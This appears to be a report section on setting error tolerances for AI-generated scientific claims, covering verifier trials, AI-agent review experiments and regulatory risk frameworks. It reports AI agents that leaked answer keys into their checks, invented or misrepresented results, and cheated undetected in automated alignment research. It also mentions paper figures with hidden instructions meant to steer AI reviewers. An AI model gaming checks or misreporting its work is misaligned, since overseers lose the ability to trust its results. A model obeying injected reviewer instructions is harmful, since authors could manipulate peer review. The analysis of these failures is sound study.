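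Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on three sets of mathematical solutions that were already marked right or wrong. They used fairly weak models to imitate a stronger model working on problems at the edge of its ability. The table shows the miss rates for one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, with false alarms limited to 5%. "Voting" means asking the model 16 times whether the whole solution is wrong.

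| Solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition (108) | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify, competition-level problems (200) | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| First Proof, research-level problems (94) | 64% | 42% | 38% |

Compared with voting, OSVerify reduced the number of wrong solutions left for experts by an average of 46%, or 57% after the researchers trained the judging step. Review time may fall by less, because the wrong solutions that still pass may be the subtle ones, which take longest to review.

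The number of solutions that experts have to read for each correct one they find is

1 + (1 − b)m/[b(1 − f)]

Here b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. If 1% of solutions are correct, experts without a filter read 100 solutions for each correct one. At the First Proof miss and false alarm rates, voting reduces this to about 68, OSVerify to 45 and the trained version to 40. Even with the trained version, experts still read 39 wrong solutions for each correct one.

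The table somewhat overstates performance because the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested it on. They also ran a fairer test on the Putnam set, using 100 other correct solutions to set the thresholds. At the 5% limit, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 wrong solutions and 2 of 50 correct ones, while voting could not reject anything. The First Proof set has only 35 correct solutions, so the 5% limit allowed one false alarm. A laboratory would need far more examples to be confident that it was losing no more than 5% of its discoveries.

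With stronger models, OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the team reviewed, and human experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still held after corrections. This shows that a filter can help improve papers as well as reject them, but the number of confirmed mistakes does not show how many false objections experts had to read.

### What 936 AI agents caught and missed

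*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint from November 2026, describes a much larger trial of AI review. For 12 weeks, 35 human-run laboratories operated 936 AI agents, which wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). Most of their experiments trained or tested small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

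One laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees read only the text of each paper. In a test on 16 flawed drafts, the referees caught the flaw in 11. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly described the limitation. The agent that edited the journal wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". With a miss rate of 31% and a false alarm rate of 63%, this kind of review achieves very little. If half the drafts were flawed and every objection led to rejection, 45% of the accepted drafts would still be flawed.

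Checking the code worked better. While a credit outage kept the referees offline, the editor inspected the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes:

- One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- One prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

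After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. The main conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 cases where referees had called the problem major, and in 24 of the 120 where they had called it minor. Text-only review therefore helped suggest what to test, but an editor who ignored the minor criticisms would have missed nearly a quarter of the failures.

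Agents also recomputed headline results from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence against invented numbers, but *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that an agent can report a real number for the wrong experiment. A program that only searches the output files for the number would miss this error, so it also has to check which experiment, measure and run produced the number.

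The agents were much worse at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. Rerunning the code would not expose this mistake, because the calculation can be correct.

In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections in total. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* quotes one agent announcing an "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". These figures cover one laboratory and do not show how many wrong claims went uncorrected, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of self-correction.

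Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* notes other limits of the study, which covered only computational research, has not been peer reviewed, and relied on the laboratories' own reports of how much people had intervened. The text-only journal's 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, or about four cents each, so laboratories will be tempted to use this kind of review even where it works badly.

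### How checks combine

A second reviewer helps most if the two miss different errors. Suppose each misses 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of errors (20% of 20%) get past both, compared with 20% if they have exactly the same blind spots. The middle column below shows the case where half of the errors each reviewer misses are ones that every reviewer would miss.

| Number of reviewers | Independent | Half the missed errors are shared | All the missed errors are shared |
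|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% | 20% |

With partly shared blind spots, the second reviewer is worth having, but the third adds almost nothing.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them. The 60% figure includes some chance agreement, because the questions were multiple-choice, and it doesn't measure how often two models miss the same flaw in a paper. It is still a good reason not to multiply two models' miss rates as if their errors were independent.

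When Nie and colleagues raised the number of votes from 16 to 64, the share of wrong Putnam solutions that voting caught went from 41% to 40%, and the share for First Proof did not change. OSVerify found a mistake in a number theory paper that human readers and 12 rounds of review with Claude and GPT models had missed. In a protein design competition, one team used a separate agent as a reviewer. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, this helped, but the agents shared assumptions.

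A model has even less independence when it reviews its own work, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites evidence that models favour their own output. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) proposes as a minimum standard that the system or model producing a claim should not be the only mechanism that accepts it. Review by a closely related model would meet this standard but miss many of the same errors. Authors can also exploit a weakness that AI reviewers share. Torres describes published papers whose figures contained hidden instructions that could steer AI reviewers.

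Self-review can catch errors when the reviewer has specific evidence to compare. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results. A coordinating agent told to double-check their work caught all five. Its review of the finished papers was less useful. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that self-review mostly returned "weak reject" on a paper that the human experts rejected outright. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their review tools. Their reviews raised many of the experts' objections, but according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction.

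Two checks are more likely to miss different errors if they use different evidence, for example when one runs the code and the other examines whether the conclusion follows. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested such a pair by planting defects in scientific software. An automatic gate applied fixed rules, and an AI reviewer then read the code. Without the reviewer, most defects got through. The gate could not detect six of the defects, so only the reviewer could stop those. When the researchers switched off individual gate checks, the reviewer also caught every defect that those checks had stopped.

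The AI reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 versions with no planted defect, while the gate passed them all. Most of the reviewer's objections identified real weaknesses, but someone still had to deal with them. False alarms accumulate when any reviewer can reject a claim. If two independent reviewers each reject 10% of correct claims, together they reject 19%. The laboratory could instead reject a claim only when both object, which lowers the false alarm rate to 1%. But if each reviewer misses 20% of errors, together they would then miss 36%.

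A laboratory can measure how often two reviewers miss the same errors by giving both the same set of planted errors. Queen and colleagues built a suitable test by taking 50 claims from an AI-written report and corrupting 25 of them in eight ways. The corrupted claims can be used to measure the miss rate, and the other 25 to measure the false alarm rate if they are correct. If each reviewer misses five of the 25 corrupted claims and their misses are independent, they should have about one missed claim in common. If both miss the same five, the laboratory should replace one of the reviewers with a different kind of check.

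### Auditing a random sample

A laboratory can also estimate the error rate among unread claims by checking a random sample. If n checks find no errors, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. This follows because, if a share e of the claims is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when e is about 3/n.

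| Tolerance | Checks needed if none finds an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One error does not mean the system has failed, but the laboratory then needs a larger sample. To support a tolerance of 1%, it would need 473 checks with one error or 628 with two. As with ordinary statistical tests, it should decide in advance when to stop checking.

A system will pass reliably only if its true error rate is far below the tolerance. The chance that 299 checks find no errors is only 22% if the true rate is 0.5%, and 74% if it is 0.1%.

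The 3/n rule depends on three conditions:

- **The sample is random.** If reviewers choose the shortest proofs or the ones they understand best, the result applies only to claims like those. Software should draw the sample after the system has finished, so that neither the system nor its operators can prepare the chosen claims.
- **The check finds errors.** If reviewers miss 75% of errors, as in the first of the planted-error trials, 300 clean checks support a limit of only about 4%. The laboratory would need about 1,200 to support 1%.
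- **The system and its problems stay the same.** A new model, a new prompt or a move to harder questions makes the old sample much weaker evidence.

The time needed for checking limits which tolerances a laboratory can verify. If a specialist needs a day to check a proof, the 299 checks for a 1% tolerance would take more than a year of working days, while the 59 checks for a 5% tolerance would take about three months. A 5% tolerance is therefore realistic for difficult proofs, but 1% is realistic mainly for claims that reviewers can check in minutes. Small batches need fewer checks. If a laboratory has only 200 claims, 126 checks that find no errors are enough to be 95% confident that no more than two of the 200 are wrong.

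The laboratory should also sample the candidates its filter rejects. Otherwise it won't know whether the filter is discarding discoveries at a higher rate than it did in testing.

### Which claims to review first

A random sample estimates the average error rate but may not include the claims that could do the most damage. For those, the laboratory can compare the expected loss from leaving each claim unchecked with the time a check would take:

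| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Hours to check | Expected loss per hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wheat variety is ready to sell without field trials | 10% | $1,000,000 | 20 | $5,000 |
| A dataset that ten projects use is sound | 5% | $400,000 | 5 | $4,000 |
| A gene is worth a breeding project | 30% | $40,000 | 6 | $2,000 |
| A side result that nobody uses is true | 50% | $0 | 2 | $0 |

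With 25 hours available, the laboratory should check the first two claims, even though they are the least likely to be wrong. If it started with the most doubtful claims, it would spend eight hours on the last two and not have enough time left to check the wheat variety. When reviewers are better at finding errors in some claims than others, the laboratory should multiply each claim's expected loss by the share of errors reviewers would catch.

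The dataset ranks second because ten projects depend on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows how such dependence can multiply the damage from a missed error. It gave coding agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects, with each request building on the code from earlier ones. Agents that could complete most of the requests in isolation completed only about half of the chains. When agents reviewed code, they could barely tell whether it was correct. But agent-written code that had passed verification was nearly as good to build on as human code, so the main problem was building on work that nobody had properly checked.

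The best time for a laboratory to review a claim is therefore before other work depends on it. The laboratory can record which results each new claim uses, and require expert review of a claim once a set number of projects depend on it. If an error turns up later, the same record shows which projects to stop.

The chances and losses in such a table are estimates, and a claim that seems safe may be wrong for a reason nobody considered. The laboratory should therefore reserve some review time for the random sample. It should calculate its overall error rate from that sample alone, because it chose the priority claims for their stakes.

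## Risk-management frameworks and how well they fit discovery

A laboratory that checks a sample of its claims can estimate how many are wrong, but somebody still has to decide how many are too many. Engineers, hospitals and regulators have made similar decisions for decades and written general procedures for them. Most of these procedures let the user set the limit, but they specify what to consider and who should be accountable for the decision.

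### ISO 31000

ISO 31000 is the International Organization for Standardization's general guide to managing risk. Its 2018 edition defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. An organisation first describes its objectives and circumstances. It then sets *risk criteria*, which state how much risk it will take and of what kind. After that, it lists the risks, estimates how likely and serious each one is, and compares them with the criteria.

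Setting a tolerance before measuring the error rate makes it harder to excuse a high one. Suppose a laboratory learns that 20% of its checked claims are wrong and only then asks whether 20% is acceptable. It has already spent the money, so a tolerance of 25% will look reasonable. If it had written down a tolerance of 9% beforehand, it would have to find a better check or explain why it had changed its mind. ISO allows organisations to change their criteria and advises them to keep the criteria under review.

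The wheat laboratory might set a criterion that no more than 9% of the gene claims it passes to seed companies may be wrong. It would measure this with a random sample every quarter, and the head of the breeding programme would be responsible for the result. ISO 31000 supplies every part of this example except the 9%, which comes from the threshold formula.

### The NIST framework

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It does not prescribe a tolerance, because the right level depends on the application and may change over time, so each organisation has to determine and document its own. However, NIST says that if an AI system is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, people should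 stop developing and using it until they can manage the risk.

NIST also concedes that a risk-management framework may not be readily applicable where people do not yet know how to specify a tolerance. Much open-ended research is in this position.

The framework is voluntary, and NIST calls it "use-case agnostic". NIST is now revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those changes would not affect the passage on tolerance, though the revised version may differ in other ways.

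NIST adapts the framework to particular fields by publishing profiles. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. A funder or scientific society could write a similar profile for discovery, but it would have to choose the figures that NIST does not specify.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law instead requires "reasonably practicable" precautions. In 1949, after a roadway in a coal mine collapsed and killed a miner, the Court of Appeal ruled on what that meant. The mine's owner could omit a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it required were grossly disproportionate to the risk. Engineers call the resulting rule ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

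The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, later added outer limits. In 2001 it suggested that workers should face a yearly risk of death no higher than one in 1,000, and the public no higher than one in 10,000. It treated risks below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, an employer has to keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

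An error tolerance lets a laboratory stop checking once its residual error rate is low enough, but ALARP requires it to continue. In the wheat example with a loss of $1 million, two independent checks reduce the error rate to 2.5%, within the 9% tolerance. The table shows what further checks with the same error rates would cost and save for each claim that reaches them, assuming their errors are also independent.

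| Check | Cost, including correct claims lost | Loss prevented | Cost divided by loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | $5,900 | $22,700 | 0.3 |
| Fourth | $6,000 | $2,400 | 2.5 |
| Fifth | $6,000 | $260 | 23 |

An ordinary cost-benefit comparison justifies the third check but not the fourth. If "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, ALARP also requires the fourth check, but not the fifth.

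About $5,000 of each $6,000 is the value of correct claims that the check wrongly rejects. A safety officer who counted only the $1,000 spent on running the check would require the fifth as well. ALARP comes from industries where a precaution mostly costs money, and it works badly for discovery unless somebody counts the lost discoveries.

The rule is most useful for cheap checks. Searching a database for each reference in a paper costs very little, so ALARP would require it even of a journal whose error rate was already well within its tolerance. The duty also grows as checks become cheaper. If a proof that costs $1 million to formalise this year costs $1,000 in a few years, a mathematician may no longer be justified in leaving it unchecked.

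### Credibility assessment

Credibility assessment fits scientific models more closely. It comes from V&V 40, a 2018 standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote for computer simulations of medical devices. An engineer might simulate how a stent bends inside an artery and use the result in place of a laboratory test. Under the standard, the engineer works out how much harm relying on the simulation could cause. The greater the risk, the more evidence the engineer needs about, for instance, how closely the test conditions match the real ones.

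The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, adapted this method for AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
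4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible enough for that risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk combines two ratings. *Model influence* is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious the outcome of a wrong answer to the question would be.

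In one of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use an AI model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of being observed for 24 hours. Nothing else informs the decision, so the model's influence is high. A wrong answer could kill someone, so the consequence is also high. The model risk is therefore high.

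In the other example, an AI system inspects vials to see whether they contain the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume could lead to a medication error, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch by other means, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium. The model may be no more accurate than the one in the first example, but the FDA stresses that model risk is the risk of a bad decision, not a property of the model.

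If a model is not credible enough for its risk, the company can collect more evidence about it, change the modelling approach, add safeguards or stop using it for that purpose. The company can also reduce the model's influence by bringing in other evidence. A laboratory could likewise treat a doubtful claim as one of several reasons for an experiment.

The FDA wants stricter performance criteria for high-risk models but gives no figures. It also notes that some risk-management tools factor in how easily people would detect the harm. A laboratory should factor this in too, since losses grow while an error stays hidden.

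### Status of the FDA guidance

The FDA published the guidance as a draft in January 2025. A government database still listed it as a draft in July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by late November. Even a final version would consist of recommendations, so companies could use another approach that satisfied the law.

Leadership changes at the FDA make it hard to predict when the draft will be finalized. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, have left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads the FDA's agency-wide work on AI. The acting commissioner says AI is still a top priority. Anyone looking for a final version may also need to search for "super intelligence", which federal agencies now write in place of "artificial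 intelligence" under an executive order (FDA, 2026).

The FDA has continued to take a risk-based approach. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes ten principles that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued together in January 2026.

The FDA's draft does not cover drug discovery or office tasks such as writing documents. A company can therefore use an AI system to choose a drug target without following any of the seven steps. It would need to follow them if it later used an AI model to produce evidence that the drug was safe.

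### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive law on AI, exempts most research. One exemption covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Another covers research, testing and development work on an AI system before it is sold or put into service.

Both exemptions have limits:

- **The purpose must be research alone.** A system that a university builds only to search for new materials is exempt. A general-purpose chatbot does not become exempt because a chemist uses it, and its developer still has to meet the Act's requirements.
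- **Tests in real-world conditions are not covered by the exemption for work before release.** A hospital cannot try an unfinished diagnostic system on its patients and call that development.
- **The exemption ends when the use changes.** If a company sells a diagnostic product that began as a research system, the product has to comply.
- **Other laws still apply.** The Act does not relax the rules on clinical trials, personal data or dangerous chemicals.

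The Act requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as many medical devices, to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the system's intended purpose. The remaining risk must be acceptable. This resembles an error tolerance, but the developer chooses the threshold, so the Act would not give a laboratory a figure to use even if it applied to that laboratory.

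### Four discoveries compared

A laboratory can still use the FDA's method on discoveries that the FDA excludes. The ratings in this table are judgments about typical cases.

| | Open conjecture | New material | Drug target | Method for making AI safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the conjecture true? | Which compounds should we try to make? | Should we develop a drug that acts on this protein? | Is this AI model safe enough to release? |
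| Context of use | An AI-written proof is the only evidence, and others will cite the result | A model's predictions narrow the choice, and chemists make the final selection | An AI analysis adds to evidence from genetics and cell experiments | An AI-designed method is applied to the model, and the test results support the release |
| Influence | High | Medium | Medium | High if there is little other evidence |
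| Consequence of error | Low at first | Low: a few wasted weeks | High cost, but no risk to patients until a trial | Very high, and possibly irreversible |
| Available checks | Formal proof, plus a specialist who reads the formal statement | Making the compound and examining its structure | Switching off the gene, and repeating the work in a second laboratory | Benchmarks, hidden tests, outside testers, monitoring after release |
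| Strictness | Medium, but near-certainty may be affordable | Loose | Medium, then high before a human trial | The highest of the four |

The ratings depend on the question being asked, so they can differ within a field. If the laboratory makes a compound and announces that it is new, as the A-Lab did, the software's interpretation of the X-ray pattern may be the only evidence, so the software's influence is high. Other chemists may then build on the claim, so it needs a much stricter standard than the choice of which compounds to make.

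Likewise, a drug target can move from medium to high strictness without any change in the evidence, because the decision has changed from whether to spend money to whether to give people the drug.

The comparison also shows that developers deciding whether to release an AI model have the weakest checks, even though they may have the most to lose from an error. Mathematicians have the most reliable check and often the least to lose.

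### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is a good test of the last column. The risk is low if people use its agents' methods for correcting faults in AI models only to decide what to study next, because a bad method wastes some time and people can repeat the tests.

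The risk is much higher if a developer relies on one of these methods when releasing a model. The study's title refers to "well-characterized" failures, meaning faults that researchers can already describe. A benchmark can show how often a known fault occurs before and after the correction, but a good score is weak evidence about faults that nobody has described, and the decision to release depends on those too.

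Suppose cheating went undetected as often as the study caught it, 2.4% of the time, and a developer has 100 methods to choose from. If the cases are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one involves undetected cheating. Cheating often produces a very high score, so a developer that picks the best-scoring method could easily pick a false one.

It would also be hard to show that the error rate for release decisions was low enough. If a wrong release did 999 times as much harm as a correct one did good, the tolerance would be 0.1%. A random sample would need about 3,000 decisions without an error to support a rate that low, and no developer has made that many comparable release decisions.

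In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) recommend that before building anything, developers compare the performance a task requires with the performance they can realistically expect. Their simplest example is speech recognition, where moderate accuracy is enough for voicemail but not for court transcripts. By this comparison, an automatically discovered safety method is suitable as a research lead but not as the main reason to release a powerful model.

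The FDA's remedy of reducing the model's influence is the most practical one. A developer could require tests that the agents never had access to, ask outside researchers to attack the corrected model, and release it to a small group first. These measures add little if they all depend on the same assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

### What does not fit

All these frameworks work best when people know what they are deciding, what could go wrong and how often it does, but in discovery any of these can be unknown.

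**A discovery's purpose may not exist yet.** The researchers who reported the CRISPR repeats in 1987 could not have listed gene editing as a context of use. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy was confident that his discoveries would never make any practical difference to the world, but number theory, his main subject, has been essential to encryption since the 1970s. At the time, a laboratory would have correctly rated the consequence of an error in either field as low.

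**The hazards may be unknown.** Unlike an engineer simulating a stent, who can list the ways stents fail, a laboratory that finds a new class of compounds has no list of hazards and may not know which tests to run.

**There may be no failure rate to measure.** Counting failures requires a fixed definition of failure. Yang and colleagues argue that in discovery the evaluator may itself turn out to be wrong, because it rewards a proxy for what matters or omits a property nobody thought to measure. A criterion the laboratory set in advance, as ISO advises, would then be precise but irrelevant. Yang and colleagues also point out that showing a question to be untestable with current measurements can be progress, though a simple count would probably record it as a failed attempt.

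The frameworks do acknowledge some of this. NIST asks organisations to document the risks they cannot measure, which at least keeps people from mistaking an unmeasured risk for no risk.

The FDA faces a similar problem with medical devices that use generative AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes the agency's August 2026 discussion paper on these devices. The FDA thinks exhaustive testing may be impractical because their inputs and outputs have no clear bounds. It is considering an approach based on how hospitals assess doctors, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by a trial under realistic conditions.

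The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. A laboratory could make the same trade with a scientific claim. This works well if errors show up quickly and people can undo the damage, but poorly for a theory of disease that might mislead researchers for a decade.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to set a separate error tolerance for each stage, from proposing a candidate to acting on it. Mo suggests a version with three levels of review. Software would check everything for consistency, people would inspect random samples and flagged results, and specialists would fully review high-stakes claims. Agents could explore freely, but review would become stricter when someone was about to assert a claim. An agent with a long record in a field would get lighter supervision than one working on something new.

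The weak point is the boundary between stages, because researchers seldom formally decide that a hypothesis is now a fact. They mention it in one paper, assume it in the next and stop testing it. Mo would add checkpoints, for example after a set number of experiments, where a person must review the work before it can continue. She accepts that such a system would cost money and that detailed logs could expose sensitive data.

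A second repair is to label each claim with its verification status, as OpenAI did when it marked which of its October manuscripts had formal proofs. A label of only "verified" is risky because readers may think it covers more than it does. A useful label would include the exact statement checked, the method, the measured error rate for claims of that kind, and the use the laboratory intended. A seed company could get most of what it needs from a label such as "Passed two statistical checks; about 2.5% of such claims are wrong; tested for choosing breeding projects."

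Labels also have to stay with a claim when later work relies on it. Papers that cite retracted work rarely mention the retraction, and a label as mild as "not formally checked" would probably disappear even more often. When one result depends on others, software could give it the weakest label among its essential premises.

The label lets people reassess a claim when somebody finds a new use for it. The FDA already applies this principle to laboratory methods that replace animal tests, such as chips lined with human cells. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) reports that the agency's database of past cases carries a warning that accepting a method in one review is not a general approval, so the method has to suit each new question.

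Reassessment does not always require repeating all the work. If the new use stays within the conditions tested, the new user can compare the error rate on the label with its own tolerance and run a further check only if the rate is too high. The new user should usually be responsible for reassessment, because the laboratory that made the claim may not know about the new use. Mo's proposal to flag everything that depends on a changed result covers cases where the evidence changes but the use stays the same.

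None of these repairs deals with dangerous findings, because an error tolerance limits the harm from wrong claims, and some claims do harm because they are correct. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described reversing a drug-discovery model so that it favoured toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them. Even if 90% of the predictions were wrong, 4,000 would be right, so a high error rate offers little protection.

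More checking can make this kind of finding more dangerous, because a laboratory that confirms that a molecule is a potent poison has also produced better instructions for making one. Findings like this need separate rules on what a system may search for, who may see the results and whether anyone may test them. People outside the laboratory should help set those rules because they bear most of the risk.

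### Would formal risk management suppress unusual results?

Many researchers would object that these procedures reward the predictable. A committee that sets criteria in advance can draw only on what it already knows, and can easily treat a result that does not fit as an error. Evidence suggests that reviewers favor predictable work even without a formal framework. In 2016 Kevin Boudreau and colleagues reported an experiment at a medical school in which 142 researchers rated 15 research proposals and gave the most novel ones lower ratings. In 2017 Jian Wang and colleagues found that highly novel published papers were more likely to become very highly cited, but took longer to gain recognition and tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

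The damage could be large and hard to see. In the earlier example, 99 of every 100 correct claims are worth 5 and one is worth 9,505. If a framework leads reviewers to reject half of the exceptional claims and none of the others, the false alarm rate rises by only half a percentage point, but the laboratory loses 48% of the value of its discoveries.

Paperwork could also be a problem. If each assessment took half a day, a laboratory with 500 candidates a month would need 250 working days to assess each month's candidates individually. It would have to write one assessment for a whole class of candidates, as in the FDA's examples, where one assessment covers all the vials of a drug. The FDA also expects to ask for very little information about some low-risk models.

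The objection is strongest when people apply these frameworks to proposals and early experiments. The FDA and the EU have largely kept their rules away from that stage, and funders would be wise to do the same except where an experiment could hurt someone. The objection is much weaker when a company is about to sell a product or a doctor is about to treat a patient, because an unusual result is more likely than most to be a mistake, and other people will bear the consequences.

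Credibility assessment also has an advantage over informal judgment here because it rates a claim by its influence and consequences, so a strange theorem and an ordinary one get the same rating if nobody depends on either. Mo's checkpoints are less neutral, since one of her triggers for human review is an output that departs from the expected pattern. That is reasonable if reviewers normally respond by repeating the work, but harmful if they normally discard the result.

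A written tolerance can protect unconventional work. If a funder has agreed in advance that 95% of a programme's hypotheses may fail, a researcher with 19 failures and one success is within the agreed limit. Without that agreement, the researcher may have to defend each failure separately and will probably choose safer hypotheses next time.
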